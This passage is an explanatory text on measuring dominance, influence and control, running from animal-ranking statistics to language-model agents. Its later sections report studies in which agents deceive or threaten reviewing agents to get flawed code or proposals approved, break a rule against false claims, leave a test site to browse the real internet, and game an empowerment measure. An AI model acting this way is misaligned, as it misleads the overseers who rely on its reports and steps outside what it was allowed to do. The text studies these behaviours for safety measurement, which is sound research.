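3. Add them up again, but multiply each chance by that opponent's own *w*. Call this *w*₂.
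4. Do the same with *i*'s chances of losing, which gives *l* and *l*₂.
5. David's score is *w* + *w*₂ − *l* − *l*₂.

Agent A's chances of beating its three opponents are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.75, which add up to a *w* of 2.55. The other three values are 2.95, 0.45 and 0.85, which gives A a score of 4.2. To compare groups of different sizes, de Vries and colleagues add *N*(*N* − 1)/2 to the score and divide by *N*, the number of agents. The result lies between 0 and *N* − 1, and for A it is (4.2 + 6)/4 = 2.55.

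This is the same as A's *w*. The normalised score always equals *w* when every pair has met, because the weighting in steps 3 and 4 cancels out. The weighting matters when some pairs have not met. If A and D had never met, A's *w* would fall to 1.80, barely above B's 1.75, but its normalised score would fall only to 2.43.

The *Elo rating*, which comes from chess, instead updates after every contest. If A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, A's expected score is

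*E*_A = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

and its new rating is *R*_A + *K*(*S*_A − *E*_A). *S*_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and *K* sets how far one result can move a rating. The table shows the ratings at which each agent's expected number of wins over the whole record equals its actual number, with an average of 1,000.

| Agent | Wins out of 27 | David's score | Normalised score | Elo rating |
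|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4.2 | 2.55 | 1,290 |
| B | 16 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1,055 |
| C | 8 | −2.2 | 0.95 | 855 |
| D | 6 | −3.0 | 0.75 | 800 |

With a *K* of 40, A would gain only 2 points by beating D again, but D would gain 38 by beating A. The order of the contests also affects the ratings. If two agents start at 1,000 and each wins once, whichever won last ends up about 5 points ahead. This is useful when ranks are changing but a problem when they are stable. Researchers can repeat the calculation with the contests in random orders and report the spread, as in *Genetic relatedness and morphology as drivers of interspecific dominance hierarchy in hummingbirds*.

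### Linearity and steepness

We can calculate these scores for any record, so we need a separate test of whether the results form one order. Landau's *linearity index* is

*h* = 12/(*n*³ − *n*) · Σ [*V* − (*n* − 1)/2]²,

where *n* is the number of agents, *V* is how many of the others an agent dominates, and the sum runs over all agents. It is 1 if the first agent dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on. It is 0 if everyone dominates equally many. According to *socialh*, a paper on software for ranking farm animals, researchers generally call a hierarchy strongly linear if *h* is above 0.9.

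Our four agents have an *h* of 1, but this is weak evidence of a hierarchy. If a coin toss decided who dominates in each of the six pairs, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes would be a perfect order. A larger group gives a more useful test. De Vries and colleagues found a linearity of 0.86 in seven bonobos, and chance would produce a value at least that high about 3% of the time. *Dominance relationships in a family pack of captive arctic wolves* points out that pairs that never meet lower the index even if there are no cycles. One alternative, *triangle transitivity*, considers only sets of three individuals that have all met each other, and counts how many form an order instead of a cycle. Three quarters of these sets would form an order by chance.

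Linearity depends on which agent usually wins each pairing, not on the margin. De Vries and colleagues therefore define *steepness* as the slope of the straight line that best fits the normalised scores plotted against rank. Our four agents have a steepness of 0.62. If the higher-ranked agent had won every pairing by only 5 to 4, *h* would still be 1, but the steepness would be 0.10. If instead D had won three more of its contests with A, and so led that pairing by 5 to 4, *h* would fall from 1 to 0.2, while the steepness would fall only to 0.46.

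To test steepness against chance, de Vries and colleagues draw a random number of wins for each pair, recalculate the slope, and repeat this 2,000 times. None of the random slopes was as steep as the bonobos' slope of 0.63. Steepness depends on how many contests were observed. In one of their invented examples, the same shares of wins give a steepness of 0.52 when the pairs met a few times and 0.79 when they met five times as often.

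### What a ranking cannot represent

Suppose three agents play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each agent always beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three have a normalised David's score of 1 before we correct for chance, and both linearity and steepness are 0. If they meet equally often, their Elo ratings stay close together, so Elo predicts roughly even contests even though every result is certain.

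Most records lie between this case and a perfect order. We can measure how much of a record a ranking captures by splitting the record into a *transitive* part, which comes from differences in rating, and a *cyclic* part, which is the remainder. For each pair, we subtract losses from wins. We then average each agent's results, counting 0 for a contest with itself, and use the average as its rating. A's rating is (7 + 9 + 5 + 0)/4 = 5.25, and the others' are 1.25, −2.75 and −3.75.

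| Pair | Wins minus losses | Transitive part (difference in ratings) | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A against C | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| A against D | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| B against C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B against D | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| C against D | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each agent's cyclic parts add up to 0. For example, A's are 3, 1 and −4. If we square the entries and add them up, the transitive part accounts for 203 of the total of 238, or 85%, and the cyclic part for the other 35. In rock-paper-scissors, the transitive part is 0, so the cyclic part accounts for the whole total.

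The four agents form a perfect order but still have a cyclic part, because A does worse against D, the lowest-ranked agent, than the ratings imply. Elo also overestimates A here, giving it a 94% chance of beating D when A won seven times out of nine. However, a small cyclic part may mean very little. An agent that beats one opponent 90% of the time can't do much better against an even weaker one, so even a record that fits Elo perfectly will usually have some cyclic part.

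Ratings also depend on who takes part. If a second agent that always plays paper joins the rock-paper-scissors players, scissors rises to the top of the ranking and rock falls to the bottom, although none of the original three has become better or worse against the others. We had the same problem when we split outcome *c* into a letter and a telephone call, except that here we count an opponent twice instead of an outcome.

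### Hierarchies that nobody programmed

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) tests whether artificial agents form a pecking order without being told to. The agents play Chicken, choosing either *hawk* (go straight) or *dove* (swerve). A hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each.

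In their version, *Chicken Coop*, six agents pair off at random and play one round. Each agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent. Each has its own neural network and learns by a standard algorithm, with its score as the only reward. Rachum and colleagues call the share of rounds in which an agent plays hawk its *aggressiveness*. One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness in the rounds they play together is more than 0.55 higher than the other's.

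They trained 300 populations. In the four sample populations they examine in detail, every pair settled into a dominance relationship. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle. (*Universality out of order* (Holme, 2022) mentions that Schjelderup-Ebbe had already reported cycles among hens.) If each population's hierarchy were drawn at random from the 720 possible linear orders, we would expect about 245 different ones, so which agent ended up on top seems to have been arbitrary.

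It is more surprising that nearly all the hierarchies were linear, because the payoffs only give each pair a reason to settle on who yields. If each pair had settled this by an independent coin toss, only about 2% of populations would have formed a linear order. The hierarchies were probably linear because one network controls an agent's behaviour towards all its opponents, so an agent that learns to play hawk against one opponent becomes more inclined to play it against the rest. Biologists have found a similar *winner effect* in animals, where winning one contest makes an individual more likely to win the next.

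Rachum and colleagues also replaced some of the identifying numbers with random ones. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the weaker the dominance relationships became. Because this was an intervention, the result is good evidence that the hierarchies depend on agents recognising one another.

The hierarchies could also outlast most of their members. Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into a group of untrained ones, and each newcomer took the number of the agent it replaced. With two trained agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among newcomers matched the old hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents never took part in contests between newcomers, but they played hawk against some newcomers and dove against others. If newcomers learned their places only from this treatment, a linear order would settle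 half the relationships among them and leave the rest to chance, for an average match of 75%. The result therefore doesn't require the trained agents to pass on anything beyond their own habits.

The comparison with animals is weaker. In groups of 12, cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy among both the artificial agents and male mice, but Rachum and colleagues chose the learning rate that made the two look most alike. At learning rates above the one in the main experiment, agents that had settled into one rank later moved to another.

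### Skill, deference and control

Chess ratings measure skill, so a player rated 1,290 usually beats one rated 800, but the weaker player doesn't defer to the stronger one. In one group of female mangabeys, which are African monkeys, only 6 of 818 displacements from food went against the established order, according to *Impact of dominance rank specification in dyadic interaction models*. That ranking measures deference, which may have little to do with who would win a fight. Young spotted hyenas, for example, inherit their mothers' rank. In *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, Chase and Lindquist (2016) argue from experiments with hens and cichlid fish that differences between individuals do not adequately explain how hierarchies form.

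In Chicken Coop, the agents have the same options and payoffs, so they can all force the same outcomes. None can secure the payoff of 5, since the opponent might also play hawk. But the top agent can attain 5 in every contest, given that the others will yield, and the bottom agent can attain at most −2. The difference in rank comes entirely from what the agents have learned to expect of one another.

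Language models also defer to rank, at least when a prompt assigns it. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had pairs of models rate how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1. Barkett then showed each model the other's rating and let it change its own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

| First model and second model | Status in the prompt | First model defers | Second model defers |
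|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First is senior, second is junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First is senior, second is junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First is junior, second is senior | 77% | 74% |

The second row shows a clear effect of assigned status, since the two models are identical. The results don't support Barkett's other conclusion, that capability matters more than status. Barkett bases it on GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, deferring to its partner far more often than one copy of GPT-4.1-nano deferred to another. But the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one when their status was equal. Two copies of one model may also often give the same rating, in which case neither can count as deferring.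 The models are small and old. Each pair met only once, with nothing at stake, so the experiment measures deference to a title, not dominance in Drews's sense.

Experiments with language models may create a ranking by accident. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) suggests that models treat the agent a prompt mentions first as higher in status. This is a hypothesis, but experimenters can guard against the possible effect by swapping the order in which the agents are mentioned.

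An agent with a low rank can also have a great deal of control. Suppose a junior accountant gives way in every argument about desks and holidays, but the firm can't make a payment without her signature. A record of who yields to whom would still put her at the bottom. Strauss and colleagues describe a proposal by Lewis to study such *leverage*, the advantage of controlling something that others cannot take by force, alongside dominance. A win matrix can't show leverage that an agent has never used, and it may hide leverage that the agent has used if it combines contests over desks with contests over payments.

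### Whether capable agents would need a pecking order

Wentworth, who lists dominance as one of three kinds of power, suspects that evolution found it as a simple trick to prevent damaging fights among animals of limited intelligence. He expects more capable agents to rely on it much less. One reader thought he had this backwards, arguing that dominance underlies defence, law and taxes, which even very intelligent agents would need.

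Chicken Coop shows that ordinary learning can produce a hierarchy without an evolved instinct. It is much weaker evidence about capable agents, because its agents can't talk, pay one another or remember the last round, so a pair can't take turns playing hawk. Taking turns would give each of them an average of 1.5 per round, far better for an agent that now gets −2. Rachum and colleagues found that agents form hierarchies when they have few alternatives, which is roughly what Wentworth would predict.

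Santos-Lang and Homan (2025), in *MAD Chairs*, study a game in which each player picks a chair and wins the round if nobody else picked the same one. There are more players than chairs, so somebody always loses. Under a *caste* convention, the players with the best records get chairs to themselves, while the others all pick the last chair and lose every time. Under a turn-taking convention, the players who have lost most get chairs to themselves next. With three players and two chairs, one player wins every round under the caste convention, while each player wins a third of the rounds under turn-taking. A win matrix would show a steep hierarchy in the caste group and almost none in the turn-taking group, even if the players were equally able.

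Santos-Lang and Homan argue that hoarding control is suboptimal play, which a sufficiently intelligent machine would avoid. But by their analysis, a player gains nothing by breaking with either convention, turn-taking or the caste system, while everyone else follows it. A group clever enough to take turns can therefore remain in a caste system, because the players at the top have no reason to leave it and those at the bottom can't leave it one at a time.

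More capable learners might compete harder for rank. Rachum and colleagues suggest giving their agents an opponent-shaping algorithm such as LOLA, so that each agent considers how its behaviour affects the rank that others learn to give it. Such an agent might accept a few damaging clashes early on to teach the others to yield. One could test Wentworth's prediction by giving these agents a memory and a way to pay each other, then seeing whether they still settle into a pecking order.

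## Measuring control among language-model agents

Rachum and colleagues could list every option and payoff in Chicken Coop because they wrote the game. Nobody has such a list for most systems of *language-model agents*, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending a message, editing a file or running other software. Suppose a firm uses several of these agents to process invoices. Its engineers know which files each agent can open, and they can read every message the agents have sent. They don't know what each agent would do in a situation that hasn't come up, what it expects of the others, or exactly what it is trying to achieve.

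We therefore can't apply most of the earlier definitions directly. Some researchers instead calculate an agent's power from how the system is built, while others run the agents together and record what happens.

### Who can write to what another agent reads

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, draws an *influence graph* from the agents' permissions, as follows:

1. Link agent U to agent V if U can write to something that V can read, or if the two can send each other messages. Message links run both ways, because even an agent that only takes orders sends back results that may affect whoever gave them.
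2. Calculate U's *influence potential* over V. For a shared file, this is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For a message link, it is the largest distance between anything the two can act on.
3. Draw an arrow from U to V if the potential reaches a threshold that the firm has chosen.

The distance depends on how the firm arranges its files. If *D* is the depth of the smallest branch of the file tree that contains both items, the distance is 2^(−(2*D* + 1)), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitive material. Suppose an intake agent writes to a folder of scanned invoices, and a payment agent reads that folder and the supplier ledger, both in the finance branch at depth 1. The intake agent's potential over the payment agent is then 2⁻³ = 0.125. If the payment agent may also read a file in engineering, the smallest branch containing everything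 is the whole firm, at depth 0, and the potential rises to 0.5. The intake agent can't send the payment agent anything new, but the payment agent now has access to more, so misleading it could do more damage.

Parisel describes the result as a measure of risk in how a system is set up, not as evidence that any influence has occurred. An advantage of the measure is that it includes abilities nobody has used. But the payment agent may ignore what the intake agent writes, and an agent can influence another without writing anything.

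*CASPIAN* (2026), a method for detecting attacks that spread between agents, uses a similar graph only to map possible influence. It then uses the agents' activity to estimate which links carried influence. It counts one agent as influencing another if the first agent's activity helps predict the second's better than the second's own history does alone. By that standard, a man at a bus stop who always opens his umbrella a moment before his neighbour may count as influencing her, even if both are just responding to the rain.

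### Position in a network

Once we have a graph, we can ask which agents occupy important positions in it. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, review the measures that economists and political scientists use for this:

- *Degree centrality* counts an agent's links.
- *Eigenvector centrality* gives more credit for links to agents who are themselves central.
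- *Betweenness centrality* counts how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others.
- *Closeness centrality* is the number of other agents divided by the sum of the distances to them.

These can disagree even on a small graph. Suppose there are two teams of three agents, each with a leader. Teammates can all talk to each other, and a messenger connects the two leaders.

| Measure | Each leader | Messenger | Each other member |
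|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Eigenvector, with a leader set to 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Betweenness | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Closeness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The leaders come first on two measures and the messenger on the other two. Abeltino and colleagues point out that centrality depends only on the pattern of links, not on the agents' own attributes, such as authority. The messenger has the highest betweenness even if it is a program that forwards every message unchanged and controls nothing. The graph would be the same if the messenger could rewrite messages, which might give it a great deal of control.

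### Who can hold up a workflow

A junior accountant who gives way in every argument still has leverage if the firm can't pay anyone without her signature. A list of the steps in the payment process can show that leverage even if she has never refused to sign. *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues) represents a process as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as agents carry out steps. A step can happen only when the places leading into it hold enough tokens.

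They compare four measures. *Usability* is an agent's average share of the steps it can perform, with the credit for each step divided among all the agents that can do it. The *gatekeeper index* credits a step for the later steps that depend on it. The other two are the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf voting indices, which here count a coalition as winning if its members can finish the process by themselves.

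One of their examples has three steps. If we apply it to the accountant, she and two colleagues can each record and check an invoice, but only she can pay it.

| Measure | Accountant | Each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Gatekeeper index | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf | 1 | 0 |

The gatekeeper index does not capture her leverage because no step comes after payment. Usability gives her only a small lead. The published values match an average over both the unfinished runs and the finished one, so early steps count more often than late ones. If we counted only the finished run, she would score 0.56. The voting indices give her all the power, since nobody can finish without her and she can finish alone.

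The choice of index can also reverse a ranking. In a model of table football with four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, each defender has a usability of 0.15 and each attacker 0.06, because every attack starts in defence. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each defender 0.05 and each attacker 0.22, because only attackers can score.

Marino and colleagues assume that every agent acts as soon as it can and that everyone knows which final state counts as success. The first assumption fits the accountant's case poorly, because her leverage is her ability to refuse. The voting indices also become impractical in large systems, because they require checking every coalition.

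### How much an agent's actions shape what happens next

Structural measures describe what agents are permitted to do, but a confused agent may be unable to use its permissions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore estimate control from behaviour. Empowerment, as we defined it earlier, is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its future state. Song and colleagues measure how much information the actions do carry when the agent behaves as usual:

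effective empowerment = average over states *s* of *I*(action; later state | *s*),

where *I* is mutual information and the later state is a random number of steps ahead.

With text, a program can't simply count how often each state occurs, because "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x = 1, y = 2" describe the same state. The method gets around this in four steps:

1. Record what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw some time later.
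2. Convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Train a network to recognise the true later observation among false ones, once from what the agent saw and once from what it saw and did.
4. Subtract the first score from the second. The difference estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

Song and colleagues checked the method on text versions of a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the measure directly. The estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Telling the agent to reason step by step before acting raised its score from 0.01 to 0.19 bits on the grid puzzle and from 0.09 to 0.29 bits on the Tower of Hanoi.

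They then tested four models, the newest from 2025, on simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward. On a shopping site there was no such relation, perhaps because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices. In another test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09; the negative value comes from the approximation. The measure can therefore detect when an agent gains access to something, even if nobody listed that event in advance.

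It is an incomplete measure of control over other agents, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out indirect influence on what others believe and decide. Like IMPACT, it is also 0 for any agent that always does the same thing in a given state. For example, it is 0 for A in the handover game, even though A's empowerment is 1 bit.

### Telling one agent to influence another

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, give agent A a goal that depends on agent B and instruct A to pursue it by one of three means. *Persuasion* uses arguments or framing, *deception* uses false information, and *coercion* threatens B with costs or imposes them. They built five environments:

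| Environment | Situation | What A wants |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | B checks a proposal against a data protection policy | Approval |
| Code review | B checks code that contains a security flaw | Approval |
| Methodology review | B checks a report against the plan registered before the study | Approval |
| Scheduling | A and B arrange a meeting for their users | The time A's user prefers |
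| Automated research | A and B work on related experiments and share a forum | B's research to turn in an unproductive direction |

In the three reviews, B has good grounds to reject every request. In their baseline, A submits the same request without being told to influence B. In the scheduling baseline, A is told to negotiate fairly, and the research baseline measures how far B's direction drifts when A has no hidden aim. For the first four environments, Smith and colleagues paired six models as A with three as B, aimed for 100 runs of each combination, and obtained over 52,000 usable transcripts. In the research environment, they tested only persuasion.

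They report two effects. The *effect of the instruction* is the difference between all the runs in which A was told to influence B and all the baseline runs. The *effect of an attempt* is the same comparison, but includes only the instructed runs in which A tried the assigned method and broke no rules. Here are the average increases in B's approval rate across the three reviews, in percentage points.

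| Method | Effect of the instruction | Effect of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The two effects differ most for coercion, largely because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model that others may instruct to coerce needs the first column, because it reflects both willingness and ability. The second column is meant to isolate ability but is less reliable, because Smith and colleagues assigned the instruction but A decided whether to make an attempt, and A may have done so more often in runs where B was easier to influence.

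A standard correction uses only the random part of the variation. Suppose the instruction raises approval by 6 points, and A makes threats in 60% of the instructed runs and in none of the others. If the instruction affects approval only through threats, each attempt must have raised approval by 6/0.6 = 10 points on average. By this method, Smith and colleagues get 20.4 points for persuasion, 41.7 for deception and 9.5 for coercion. But the instruction also affects approval in other ways, and allowing for this lowers the estimates to about 36 points for deception and about 6 for coercion.

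A baseline run also ends with B's first decision, while an instructed A can keep arguing after a rejection until each side has sent four messages. Both effects therefore include anything B would have conceded just because A asked again. A baseline in which A could resubmit its request without trying to influence B would separate the effect of asking again from the effect of A's influence.

In scheduling, A got its preferred time in only 2.7% of baseline runs.

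| Instruction | A gets its preferred time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

A got its favourite outcome far more often through persuasion or coercion than through fair negotiation, but its average result hardly improved because it tended to hold out when B offered a compromise. The coercion runs also allowed fewer messages, which may have prevented some agreements. In the research environment, persuasion added 21 percentage points to the share of runs in which B changed direction.

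These experiments come closer to measuring control than the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, because A has a known goal and we can see whether B moves towards it. But in the reviews, A always wants approval. To meet van der Hoek and colleagues' two-sided test, A must also be able to get a sound request rejected. Otherwise we can't tell an agent that controls B's decisions from one that only exploits B's tendency to approve requests.

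### Who sways a group

When several agents discuss a question, we can try to work out from their changing answers who moved whom. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, do this with the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, which sociologists developed for human groups. Each agent's belief is a list of probabilities for the possible answers. After each round, agent *i*'s belief becomes

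*b*_*i*(*t* + 1) = γ_*i* *s*_*i* + (1 − γ_*i*)[α_*i* *b*_*i*(*t*) + (1 − α_*i*) Σ_*j* *w*_*ij* *b*_*j*(*t*)].

Here *s*_*i* is the agent's initial belief, γ_*i* its *stubbornness*, α_*i* the weight it gives to its latest belief, and *w*_*ij* the weight it gives to agent *j*. If the beliefs stop changing, each final belief is a weighted average of all the agents' initial beliefs. An agent's influence is the weight of its initial belief in the average of the group's final beliefs.

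For example, suppose A and B listen only to each other, α is 0 for both, and stubbornness is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. A's final belief is then 88% its own initial belief and 12% B's, while B's final belief is 71% A's initial belief and 29% its own. Averaging each agent's share of the two final beliefs gives an influence of 0.79 for A and 0.21 for B.

Bause and colleagues had five copies of a model discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, often with different roles, such as a doctor or a careless student. They used three models and 700 questions from three sets. The fitted equation predicted beliefs with a mean squared error of about 0.002, which means a typical probability was off by roughly 0.04. The agents that swayed the group tended to be stubborn and more confident than the others, where confidence means that the initial belief was concentrated on few answers.

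From such features, a program could tell with 90% accuracy whether an agent would be the most influential. A program that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time, because normally only one agent in five is the most influential. The fit also doesn't establish that one agent influenced another. If B reconsiders the question by itself and arrives at A's answer, the fitted weights will still indicate that A influenced B. And if all the agents start with the same belief, any set of weights fits equally well.

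*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which no answer is better than another, so answer quality can't explain which one wins. Each game has 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family, such as the large, medium and small versions of Google's Gemma 4. The answers are labels, meaningless strings such as "fmhja", and each agent starts with only its model's label in memory. At each step, one agent says a label and another adds it to its memory, which holds the last 20 labels it has heard. This continues until all the agents say the same label. The labels rotate among the models from game to game, so if one model's label keeps winning, the label itself can't be the reason.

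In all seven families tested, the label of the most capable model won most often. In the Gemma 4 family, it won 78% of 108 games, compared with 33% by chance. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, not far from chance.

Their explanation is that larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently. If 60% of the labels in memory are the same, their fitted formula predicts that the smallest Gemma model will output that label 72% of the time and the largest 77%. A small difference like this adds up over hundreds of steps. They estimated the difference from the same games it is meant to explain, so the explanation still needs an independent test.

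The prompt contains no goal for the agents and no instruction to agree. The larger model influences the convention but doesn't control it, because it isn't trying to establish any particular label.

Agents can influence people too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and agents describe the same abstract figure for 40 rounds. In each round, participants were paired at random and saw their partner's description after giving their own. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in groups of people only. They were 23% less alike when a third of the group were agents, and 14.5% less alike when half were. With 75% agents, similarity recovered, but the group talked about triangles and squares, whereas groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit". When agents made up a third of the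 group, they supplied 61% of the final vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues also told the agents in some groups to stick to their own descriptions. This intervention more than doubled the agents' influence on the group's ideas relative to their influence on its words, but made the final descriptions 10% less alike. The result is better evidence than a correlation that persistence gives an agent influence. Persistence also reduced agreement, as it did in scheduling, where agents that held out often ended up without a meeting.

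The agents in these groups all ran on one model and described the figure in similar ways before they interacted. They resemble Sam and Tess in the case where the two always vote alike. The model may therefore have a large influence even if replacing any one agent would change little.

### Changing one agent and running the rest again

Researchers could test whether confidence causes influence by making one agent sound more confident while leaving the others' initial answers unchanged. As *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, one altered action changes the history on which all later decisions depend, so researchers have to generate the rest of the interaction again, not just the next reply. They also have to repeat this many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

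Asking a model what would have happened takes less computation. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a security tool that replaces one source, such as an email, with neutral text and asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action. The model reports its own confidence in the answer, but nobody has calibrated these scores. The tool also replaces only one source at a time. If two emails contain the same malicious instruction, replacing either one leaves the other in place, so the tool can miss the influence of both. Testing groups of sources would help but would require many more runs.

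### Abilities that leave no trace

Suppose the payment agent could send any payment to a different account but has never done so. A measure based on the logs can't distinguish it from an agent that couldn't redirect a payment. The agent's permissions may show that the action is possible, but not whether the agent would know how to carry it out or get it past a reviewer.

Evaluators can test for the ability by giving the agent a goal that requires it, in a copy of the system where no real money can move. Success shows that the agent has the ability under those conditions, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Claude Opus 4.6 threatened B in only 17 of 2,221 coercion runs, which shows that it was unwilling to make threats but very little about how effective its threats would be. Smith and colleagues also found that short conversations in the research environment greatly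 understated what agents could do. Trying several prompts, longer interactions and additional training makes a failure more informative, but can never prove that the ability is absent.

### Compliance before anyone asks

When agents adapt to what they expect of each other, the most effective control may leave the least evidence. In a log of the handover game, for example, B would seem to have no influence, even though A fixes *a* because B prefers *c*.

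Smith and colleagues' results on coercion are similarly hard to interpret. B approved 943 requests after a threat. In its approval messages, 71 sentences mentioned the threats or their costs, but none gave them as a reason for approving. When B rejected a request after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on the decision. A's arguments may have convinced B, and the threats may have had no effect. One result supports this explanation: Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in the reviews and got 18% of its requests approved, the same share as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. But Smith and colleagues also suggest that the arguments may have given B a way to back down without admitting it. B would give the same reasons in either case, so its stated reasons can't show which explanation is correct.

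An experiment could give A the means to punish B in a random half of the runs, tell B truthfully whether A has them, and prevent A from mentioning them. If B approved more often when it knew that A could punish it, A's power to punish would be influencing B even though A had made no threat. To distinguish obedience from agreement, the experiment could also reverse what A wants and tell B about the change. If B's decisions followed A's wishes in both directions, agreement alone would not explain them.

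Even this experiment could miss habitual compliance. If B learned in training to defer to anything that calls itself a manager, it may do so whether or not this manager can punish it. B would then defer in both halves of the experiment, and the comparison would show no effect. We would also have to vary the title and every other cue that B might have learned to obey.

### Which goal an agent is pursuing

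Applying most of the definitions requires knowing what an agent wants, but an agent's behaviour is consistent with many goals. A could rank the outcomes of the handover game in six ways. If we know that A expects B to pick *c*, fixing *a* is A's best move under the three rankings that place *a* above *c*. If we don't know what A expects, it could be the best move under the four rankings that don't place *a* last. B never moves, so its behaviour alone rules out none of the six rankings.

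Watching A in more situations helps reveal its preferences. If A still fixes *a* when B can only pick *b*, A prefers *a* to *b*. In a deployed system, though, we rarely know an agent's expectations well enough to infer its preferences this way. A payment agent that delays an invoice may be protecting the firm's cash, checking for fraud or waiting for a reply that was lost.

Assigning goals at random avoids having to infer them. It also separates control from luck. If a goal comes about more often when one agent has it than when another does, the first agent must be making some difference. The rotating labels in Minegishi and colleagues' game serve a similar purpose, although the agents in that game don't want anything.

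However, an agent may not pursue the goal it is assigned. Smith and colleagues told A not to make anything up when persuading, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts in the reviews contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. A evidently gave more weight to approval than to the rule. Random assignment also measures control only over the goals we thought to assign, so the result still depends on which goals we include and how we weight them. And we can't infer from it what the agent would want in deployment, where nobody assigns a goal so precisely.

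### Prompts, graders and opponents

Many of these measurements depend on a language model that reads transcripts and classifies what happened. In the research environment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored how far B's direction had shifted towards A's, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction. In the reviews, a grader counted a statement as false only if the documents contradicted it. In code review, A often won approval with claims about how the software was deployed, which it couldn't have known and the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted. The grader didn't count these claims as false, so whether something was classified as persuasion or deception depended partly on which facts the researchers had put in the documents.

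The estimated effect of deception attempts is also based only on cases where A admits afterwards that it said something it believed to be false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged 18% of its false claims and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acknowledged all of its own, so the estimate gives too much weight to models that admit their deception.

Where possible, researchers should use outcomes that need no interpretation, such as the meeting time or the label that everyone ends up saying. Otherwise, they can have people grade a sample without knowing which instruction A received, and check whether a different grading model changes the result. They can also draw prompts at random from a large set and report how much the results vary. This would show how much a finding depends on wording, but not whether the set resembles the prompts people will use in practice.

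The choice of opponent matters at least as much. In scheduling, instructing A to persuade lowered its average result in five of the six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as B, and raised it in seven of the twelve pairings with the other two models. Success against an easily persuaded B shows that A can achieve a result, but not that A can guarantee it whatever B does. To estimate what A can guarantee, we can train or instruct B to resist and take the lowest success rate that A's strategy has against any opponent tested. This rate is only an upper limit on what the strategy guarantees, because a stronger opponent might lower it further. It also does not measure how much control A has over the agents it will actually meet.

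### When the measure becomes the target

A measure that works on ordinary agents may fail once somebody trains agents to score well on it. Song and colleagues' results include high scores without useful control, even from agents that nobody had trained for empowerment. In a test with simulated retail customers, small models invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. This made their actions highly informative about what they would see next, so they scored higher than larger models. On a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet, which also raised its score. An agent trained to maximise the measure could learn to do both on purpose. Song and colleagues warn of such gaming and recommend using the measure alongside tests of task success and safety.

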